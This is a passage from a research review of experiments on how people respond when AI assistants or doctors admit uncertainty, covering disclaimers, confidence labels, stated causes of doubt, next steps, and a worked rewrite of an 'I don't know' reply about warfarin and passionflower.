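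In the conversations about diet and chest discomfort, some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The ratings of the advice here come from those two conversations, while participants rated the adviser after all three:

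| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse did clearly better than either AI on every measure, and the two AIs didn't clearly differ. Still, people rated both AIs above the middle of the scale for competence and benevolence.

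Landrum and colleagues didn't vary how sure the adviser was, but they found that people rated surprising advice as less credible, by 0.20 points for diet and 0.48 for chest discomfort. This drop didn't clearly depend on whether the adviser was a nurse or an AI. If admitting doubt has the same effect as giving surprising advice, an AI that admits doubt would start from a lower rating than a nurse but lose about the same amount. That assumption is very uncertain, since an adviser can say something surprising with complete confidence.

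Differences between participants could also limit what we can learn from studies of doctors. Participants who were more skeptical of medicine, such as those who agreed that home remedies are often better than what a doctor prescribes, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. Landrum and colleagues call this their most consequential finding, but the correlation was only 0.18, so skepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in those ratings.

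### Which human is the AI competing with?

In other experiments, whether people favor the human depends partly on who the human is. People tend to rate AI below doctors. Psychologists at the University of Würzburg found that people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI was involved, even if a doctor was involved too (Bartsch, 2024, *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*). Participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually wrote them.

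This preference seems to come more from the label than the text. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people who didn't know the source largely favored the AI's answers and trusted even inaccurate ones. When the answers were labeled, people trusted those marked "Doctor" more, but the label didn't raise trust in inaccurate answers as much.

AI advice fares better when it is compared with advice from ordinary people. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave participants identical advice, labeled as coming from a person or an AI, on dating paintings, recognizing cities, guessing people's incomes and spotting sarcasm. Most participants thought an AI would be better than the average person at everything except sarcasm. They changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as AI on the other three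 tasks, and more often when it was labeled as human on sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the label made little difference to how far they moved toward the advice.

This experiment comes closest to varying both the uncertainty of the advice and its source. The advice was a mark on a scale between two answers, and a mark near the middle was less confident than one near an end. Vodrahalli and colleagues list the confidence of the advice among the few factors that consistently affected people's responses. But we can't tell from this whether low confidence counts against AI advice as much as human advice. Seeing a mark on a scale is also not much like hearing a doctor say "I'm not sure".

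Comparisons with experts outside medicine are less consistent. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered academic questions with advice labeled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". The label made no clear difference to how much weight they gave the advice. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, an experiment about the 2024 Olympics, people felt slightly more confident in their own judgments after reading information labeled as AI than the same kind of information labeled as expert. Neither experiment had an adviser admit doubt.

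People can also trust an AI less than a human but follow its advice about as much. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) asked people to judge two legal dilemmas, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole, before and after reading an argument from a human or AI adviser. Both advisers changed people's opinions by similar amounts, but participants approved of the AI less. In the second of two experiments, they rated the AI only slightly lower for performance (3.14 against 3.47) but much lower for moral qualities such as sincerity (2.54 against 3.48). Research on doctors might therefore be better at predicting how far people follow an unsure AI than how much they trust it. This is a guess, because the study's advisers always argued for one side.

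### What happens after "I don't know"

A doctor who can't explain a headache can examine the patient, order a scan and arrange another appointment, so admitting uncertainty is one step in finding out what is wrong. A chatbot can ask questions and search the web, but it can't check the patient's neck for stiffness or take a blood sample. This should make people less tolerant of uncertainty from an AI than from a doctor. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying only what the adviser could do next.

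Users may also give a chatbot less information than they would give a doctor. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) describes another Würzburg-led experiment, in which 500 people wrote reports about unusual headaches or flu-like symptoms. Reports intended for a chatbot averaged 229 characters, compared with 256 for those intended for a doctor, and were less useful for judging urgency. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, people were likewise least willing to disclose information to an AI on its own. Some of the chatbot's uncertainty may therefore come from what users leave out, though they may still blame the chatbot for it.

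A doctor who admits doubt also remains responsible for the patient, who can complain if the doctor then misses something serious. Users might see "I'm not sure" from a chatbot as a company's way of avoiding blame. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), survey respondents said that AI's lack of empathy and accountability made them trust it less, although some trusted AI more than professionals.

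A randomized trial with surgical patients gives some indirect support to the idea that people accept doubt more easily when someone is responsible. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, one group learned that information from AI may be general or uncertain and that professionals were responsible for interpreting it. These patients were then less uncertain about such information and had more trust in the clinical team than patients who received only supportive conversation.

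The effect on uncertainty was 2.5 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for a conversation. The trial also combined the message about responsibility with a fuller explanation, and it didn't test an AI that admits its own doubt.

### Do people expect machines to know?

People seem to assume that machines are more confident than people. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 participants watched a series of choices about which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. They believed they were watching either another person or a robot, and rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. The two were equally accurate and fast, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

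The gap was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). There was no clear overall gap for naming the emotion on a face, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be especially good at that. To test this explanation, Colombatto and Fleming first let people watch one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. When the two later performed equally well, people still thought the previously better one was more confident (59 against 55).

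If people assume that an AI is confident, they may not notice a mild hedge, which would fit Denecke and Gabarron's finding that a tentative chatbot sounded as confident as a confident one. If they do notice the hedge, it could disappoint them more than a doctor's would, because they expected the machine to know. Colombatto and Fleming's experiments don't show which effect is larger, because participants never heard the robot or the person express doubt.

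In another experiment, people also changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm than after equally good advice from a person. Unlike Landrum and colleagues' participants, they generally thought the machine was more competent and trustworthy. But the person giving advice was another participant, not a nurse. Most of these experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and people who have since caught chatbots making mistakes may expect less of them. Even within the first experiment, the gap in perceived confidence shrank as people watched more choices.

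### Easy alternatives and second opinions

A chatbot user who reads "I don't know" can ask another assistant within seconds, while a patient may wait weeks to see another doctor. This should make users quicker to leave, as a few of AVA's users did, but it needn't make them angrier, because they can easily get another answer. No experiment on abstention seems to have tested either effect.

Patients have more alternatives now than when Johnson and colleagues showed their tapes. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), people described checking their doctors' conclusions against an AI. Most said this strengthened their trust in the doctor, or at least didn't weaken it. One participant with stomach pain suspected a virus, but became more willing to accept the diagnosis after the AI and the doctor both attributed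 the pain to recent meals.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking therapy, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the doctor was lazier and saw more medical uncertainty. This increase in perceived uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

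These effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex humanlike, so they may not hold for a real doctor. The researchers also didn't vary whether the doctor admitted doubt. Someone who hears "I think this will help, but I'm not certain" may be less shaken when an AI disagrees, because the doctor has already allowed for being wrong. Or the disagreement may confirm a suspicion that the doctor doesn't know. An experiment could test this by having Dr. Alex express doubt to half the participants before CareBot replies.

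### Hearing doubt every day

Users may see an AI assistant admit uncertainty far more often than patients hear it from a doctor. In Gordon and colleagues' study, patients heard doubt in 71% of visits. At that rate, someone who sees a doctor four times a year will hear it about three times. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day will get 365 abstentions a year if it abstains on only 10% of them.

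Users who see repeated warnings about uncertainty could get irritated or learn to skip them, but with feedback they could also learn when to rely on the assistant, as people did in Marvin's quiz. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence affects whether people believe its answers, but that its observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether they accept them. An assistant's long record may therefore matter more than any one admission of uncertainty, and patients rarely get such a record for a doctor.

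Researchers have tested repeated doubt only on a small scale, mainly with two or four abstentions in Nahar and colleagues' experiment and with Marvin's 50 quiz rounds. In an exploratory analysis, Nahar and colleagues found that people with a high need for closure viewed AI refusals in general more negatively after seeing four abstentions than after seeing two. Neither experiment included a human adviser who was unsure equally often, so we can't tell whether people would tire of a doctor's doubts as quickly as an AI's.

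### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether users react worse to doubt from an AI than from a doctor, researchers need to vary both the adviser and the doubt expressed in the same experiment. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) called for studies that compare the influence of human and AI advisers' confidence. Several later or related experiments use part of this design.

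Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, varied whether a consultation came from a human or an AI and whether it included an explanation of the diagnosis. The explanation improved adherence and the relationship with the adviser, but an adviser can explain a diagnosis without being unsure of it. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports an experiment in which 543 Chinese adults read corrections to a false claim about flu vaccination in pregnancy. The corrections came from an AI, a health authority or an unnamed source, and were either one-sided or two-sided. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the health authority was more convincing than the chatbot, and two-sided corrections were more convincing than one-sided ones. However, a correction can present two sides without admitting doubt.

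In the experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people found sources less credible when information conflicted than when it was ambiguous. In one experiment, researchers also varied whether health information came from a doctor or a politician. Replacing the politician with an AI and adding a version with no uncertainty would produce much of the missing experiment.

The simplest version needs four groups. Everyone would read the same reply about a headache, which would come from either a doctor or an AI and be either confident or unsure. Here are some invented trust ratings out of 10:

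| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a tension headache." | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| "I'm not sure, but this sounds like a tension headache." | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Loss from the hedge | 0.5 | 1.5 |

What matters is the difference between the two losses:

$$(7.0 - 5.5) - (8.0 - 7.5) = 1.0$$

In this example, studies of doctors would badly underestimate how much trust the AI loses by being unsure. If the unsure AI scored 6.5 instead, both advisers would lose half a point, and the studies of doctors would predict the AI's loss correctly, even though people trusted the AI less from the start. Most of the label experiments therefore can't answer the question, because they measure the gap in trust between doctors and AI but not whether that gap changes when the adviser is unsure.

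The experiment would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two losses. That is four times as many as an ordinary comparison of two groups would need. Landrum and colleagues recruited slightly more than 1,400, so a study of this size is feasible.

Using identical wording would isolate the effect of the label, but it would also remove most of the differences between a real doctor and a chatbot. Researchers could add these differences back one at a time. Some participants might read "I'll order a blood test", and others "Ask your doctor for a blood test". Some could have a button that sends the question to another assistant, so researchers can count how many switch. Others could use the adviser for several weeks and learn which of its answers were right. If an AI's admission of uncertainty became more damaging only when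 the button was there, the cause would be the easy alternative rather than a special distrust of machines.

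## Which ways of admitting uncertainty keep users' trust?

No wording reliably keeps users' trust, but some ways of admitting uncertainty seem to reduce it less than others. The evidence favors an assistant that says which point it is unsure about and why, gives its best estimate if it has one, and tells the user what to do next. Most of this evidence concerns satisfaction or reliance, and the experiments that measured trust found small effects or none.

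| Choice | Better option so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a particular point, or a standing disclaimer | A particular point | Moderate for catching errors, weak for trust |
| A stated cause, or none | A stated cause | Moderate for satisfaction, weak for trust |
| Words, numbers or visual markers | A range with a best estimate for figures, no clear winner for other answers | Moderate |
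| A dead end, or a next step | A next step | Weak |

"Moderate" means at least one sizable experiment supports the verdict. "Weak" means the support comes from small studies, interviews or research on a slightly different question.

### A particular doubt or a standing disclaimer

Most major chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice never changes, users can't use it to decide which answers to check. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested whether the position of a warning matters. Fifty-two people read short passages of advice about money, health and AI. Each passage had no warning, a warning in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. Position made no clear difference to how much people said the warning had influenced them. But this measure is dubious, because people rated the warning's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there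 was no warning, compared with 3.26 for the banner.

One participant thought the warning showed that the AI was aware of its limitations, and became more confident in the information. If many users react this way, a disclaimer could keep their trust but fail as a warning. However, a single comment in a small study is weak evidence for that.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a larger test with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These measures tended to make people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance,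 and only on the logic questions. Highlighting affected reliance least and lowered people's opinion of the advice.

So a standing disclaimer can help, at least at first. Each person answered only four questions, which gave them little time to get used to the warning and start ignoring it.

Highlighting individual words may work poorly because the reason for doubt often isn't in any single word. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark the doubtful parts of long AI answers. One person noticed that an answer said something was observed in 1054 and later said it was first detected in 1968, though either date might look fine alone. The researchers then built a tool that picks out doubtful passages, explains what could be wrong and suggests how to respond. The 18 people who tried it checked answers more efficiently and with less effort than when they saw only confidence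 cues. The tool combined several features, so we can't tell which of them helped.

Expressing doubt about a specific part of an answer helps only if it's the right part, as the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues showed. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer is cruder, but it can also direct people's attention. In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw such a score reported doing their own web search for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, while people who saw no score showed no clear difference. The extra searching didn't make people's final answers more accurate.

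### Does the cause of the doubt matter?

A doctor's reputation may suffer less from saying "nobody knows" than from saying "I don't know", so an assistant might keep more trust by attributing its uncertainty to chance. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to each explanation. Eighty people estimated 12 house prices, saw a price range from an AI, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the range reflected the natural variability of prices, and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge.

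People relied less on the AI when it gave a wider range, but the stated cause of the uncertainty made no clear difference. Reliance fell about 50% more steeply when the stated cause was missing knowledge, but that difference could be due to chance. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. One group saw only the AI's range. The other also saw two ratings, from "very low" to "very high", one for uncertainty from chance and one for uncertainty from missing knowledge. On average, people moved 48% of the way toward the AI's estimate with the range alone and 45% with the ratings added, not a clear difference. But people who saw the ratings seemed more inclined to reject the advice entirely when either rating was high. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as more critical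 thinking, though rejecting advice helps only if the advice was bad.

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, found a clearer difference among 240 people who predicted health insurance costs. People relied less on the AI when it showed either kind of uncertainty than when it showed none, and they relied on it least when the uncertainty came from chance. Yet they were modestly more satisfied when they saw either kind than when they saw none.

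Attributing uncertainty to chance therefore doesn't seem to keep people relying on the advice. It could still protect the adviser's reputation, because people can think well of a forecaster while ignoring a forecast that depends mostly on luck. Both studies also used numerical predictions, so their findings may not apply when a chatbot can't tell a user what is causing a headache.

Stating the cause of uncertainty helps users decide whether to reword the question, ask an expert or stop looking. That is a better reason to state it than that users like it, for which the evidence comes mainly from Nahar and colleagues, who found that reasons made rare abstentions more acceptable. The reason should be true and specific. One user of AVA, the World Bank research assistant, suggested to Karnatak and colleagues that it replace "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this." The new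 wording sounds friendlier, but it hides whether the evidence is missing and may wrongly imply that the answer is coming.

### Words, percentages and labels

In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested formats for admitting uncertainty with 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw one chatbot reply about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the replies were wrong, and the wrong one about the drug gave five times the usual starting dose.

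Some replies came with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a prominent bubble, or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Others came with source icons or nothing extra. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the reply was right, and rated the chatbot again.

Signs of confidence had little effect. People rated high-confidence replies at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence replies at 3.62. Plain labels earned slightly more initial trust than percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. Once people knew whether the reply was right, the format made no clear difference to their trust, while the reply's correctness changed it by 1.9 standard deviations. Each person saw only one reply, so the experiment can't show how people would respond after seeing many labels and learning whether they were reliable.

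People also disagree about what percentages mean. In interviews with eight users, some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." An assistant could avoid this confusion by saying "About 3 in 10 answers like this turn out to be right", if it had the records to support the figure.

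Trust fell further after high-confidence replies than after low-confidence ones, and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes are especially damaging. This fits the older research on advisers whose mistakes people can see. But people tended to trust the high-confidence replies more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall, and the larger drop doesn't show that they ended up trusting the confident chatbot less.

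For numerical facts, the best choice is still to give a best estimate with a range, which did better than a vague warning in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. For other answers, the wording involves a trade-off, because "I'm not sure" made people less likely to agree with a poor AI but also less keen to use it.

### A dead end or a next step

When an assistant declines to answer, users ask what they can do next. AVA's users wanted it to help them reword their questions and direct them to other sources. One told Karnatak and colleagues that a person who didn't know would send you to somebody who did. Doctors who admit uncertainty also seem to lose less trust when they name the likely causes or say what will happen next.

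A partial answer may also help. Zheng and colleagues found that it was the best-liked kind of policy refusal, although leading models at the time rarely gave one. If the assistant lacks the knowledge to answer fully, it should also say what is missing.

Some users don't mind if an assistant sometimes gives no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One version advised on every decision, while the other advised on only some, and participants knew that it was selective. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

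The selective AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was no better than the other version's, so the experts weren't responding to higher quality. The researchers attribute the experts' response to how tiring it is to keep weighing advice against their own judgment. Telling users that an AI will offer advice only selectively could therefore suit a tool for professionals but put off the beginners who need help most.

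If the assistant is unsure because a request is vague, it can ask a question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the AI's recommendation. They were more satisfied than the other half (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt the assistant understood them better, but their trust in it didn't clearly differ.

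An assistant can also refer the user to someone who will take responsibility. The trial in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* offers some indirect evidence on this. Before surgery, patients whose nurses explained AI's uncertainty and the clinical team's responsibility had an average anxiety score of 9.3 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 12.5 for patients who had only a supportive conversation.

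This suggests that hearing about uncertainty needn't frighten people if they also hear who will deal with it. But the patients knew which conversation they had received, and their care didn't involve AI. The increase in trust is even less informative, because the questions about trust closely matched the nurses' script, which the other group never heard.

### Rewriting "I don't know" about a drug interaction

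Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether it is safe to start taking passionflower tablets for sleep. Assume that the assistant searches, finds no study of the combination and replies, "I don't know." Four additions would make this reply more useful:

| Step | New wording | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the bare reply with the doubt and its cause | "I couldn't find any studies of passionflower taken with warfarin, so I don't know whether they're safe together." | AI studies: Nahar and colleagues found that reasons made rare abstentions more acceptable |
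| 2. Add what is known | "Some herbal products do affect warfarin and can raise the risk of bleeding." | AI studies, but indirect: users liked partial answers better than other policy refusals |
| 3. Say who can help | "Keep taking your warfarin as prescribed, and ask your pharmacist before you start the tablets." | Mostly clinicians: the surgery trial, plus requests from AVA's users |
| 4. Say what to watch for | "If you've already taken some and notice unusual bruising or bleeding, get medical help right away." | Doctor studies alone: research on safety-netting |

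Only the fourth step rests entirely on studies of doctors. The third nearly does, because AVA's users asked for referrals but nobody tested whether referrals helped. The safety-netting studies also don't show whether the right patients return. The main argument for the last two steps is that they protect the user if the combination turns out to be dangerous.

The new reply doesn't include a clarifying question, because the request is already clear and evidence is what's missing. If the person had written only "a blood thinner", the assistant should have asked which one. The reply doesn't include a percentage either, because the assistant would have to invent it.

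Nobody has tested the complete reply, and the additions could interfere with one another. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them judge the answer. A reader might also see "some herbal products" and assume that passionflower isn't one of them. Researchers could test the reply by asking readers whether they think the combination is safe and what they would do next.

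### When keeping trust is the wrong aim

A style that keeps users' trust can also keep their trust in wrong answers. The study of clarifying questions provides the clearest evidence. Two thirds of the AI's recommendations broke one of the participant's stated requirements, whether or not the AI had asked questions first:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
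| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

For example, one buyer needed a smart lock installed within a week. The AI asked whether the buyer wanted to install it personally, then recommended a lock that fit the answer but would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the decision the AI had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also reported less need to double-check when the AI had asked about that part. Perhaps they saw that the AI had followed their preference and assumed that it had dealt with everything else.

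Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the AI match people's preferences and so gave them less reason to ask for changes. The study kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups, but real clarifying questions might prevent some.

One reply to the objection is that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of trust. By that standard, the questions hardly helped, because they mostly made people more willing to accept any recommendation, correct or faulty. Without the questions, people accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones. With the questions, the difference was 24 points.

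Whether the friendly questions do more harm than good depends on how often the assistant is right. At the rates in the table, if 90 of an assistant's 100 recommendations were correct, the questions would lead users to accept about 13 more correct recommendations and one more faulty one. If only a third were correct, as in the experiment, users would accept about 5 more correct recommendations and 9 more faulty ones.

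Appropriate reliance is also harder to achieve than satisfaction. Developers can easily count satisfied users, but they often don't know which answers were right. Even in an experiment where the right answers were known, Bo and colleagues found that most of the interventions they tested reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

Being honest about uncertainty and keeping users' trust conflict most clearly when people trust an assistant more than it deserves, because an honest admission should then lower their trust. They also conflict when the assistant guesses wrong and the user never finds out. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study lost trust in the confident chatbot because the researchers told them about its mistakes, but a real user who isn't told might go on trusting it for years.

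When people trust an assistant too little, keeping their trust can also improve their decisions. The self-described experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment accepted less and less of the AI's advice, even though it was sound. The selective version slowed this decline, which probably improved their decisions.

Some designs might serve both aims. Zheng and colleagues, who ran the clarifying-question study, suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked and which remain uncertain. After recommending the lock, the assistant could add, "You can install this one yourself, but I haven't confirmed that it will arrive within a week." The buyer might be a little less satisfied but would know to check the delivery date.
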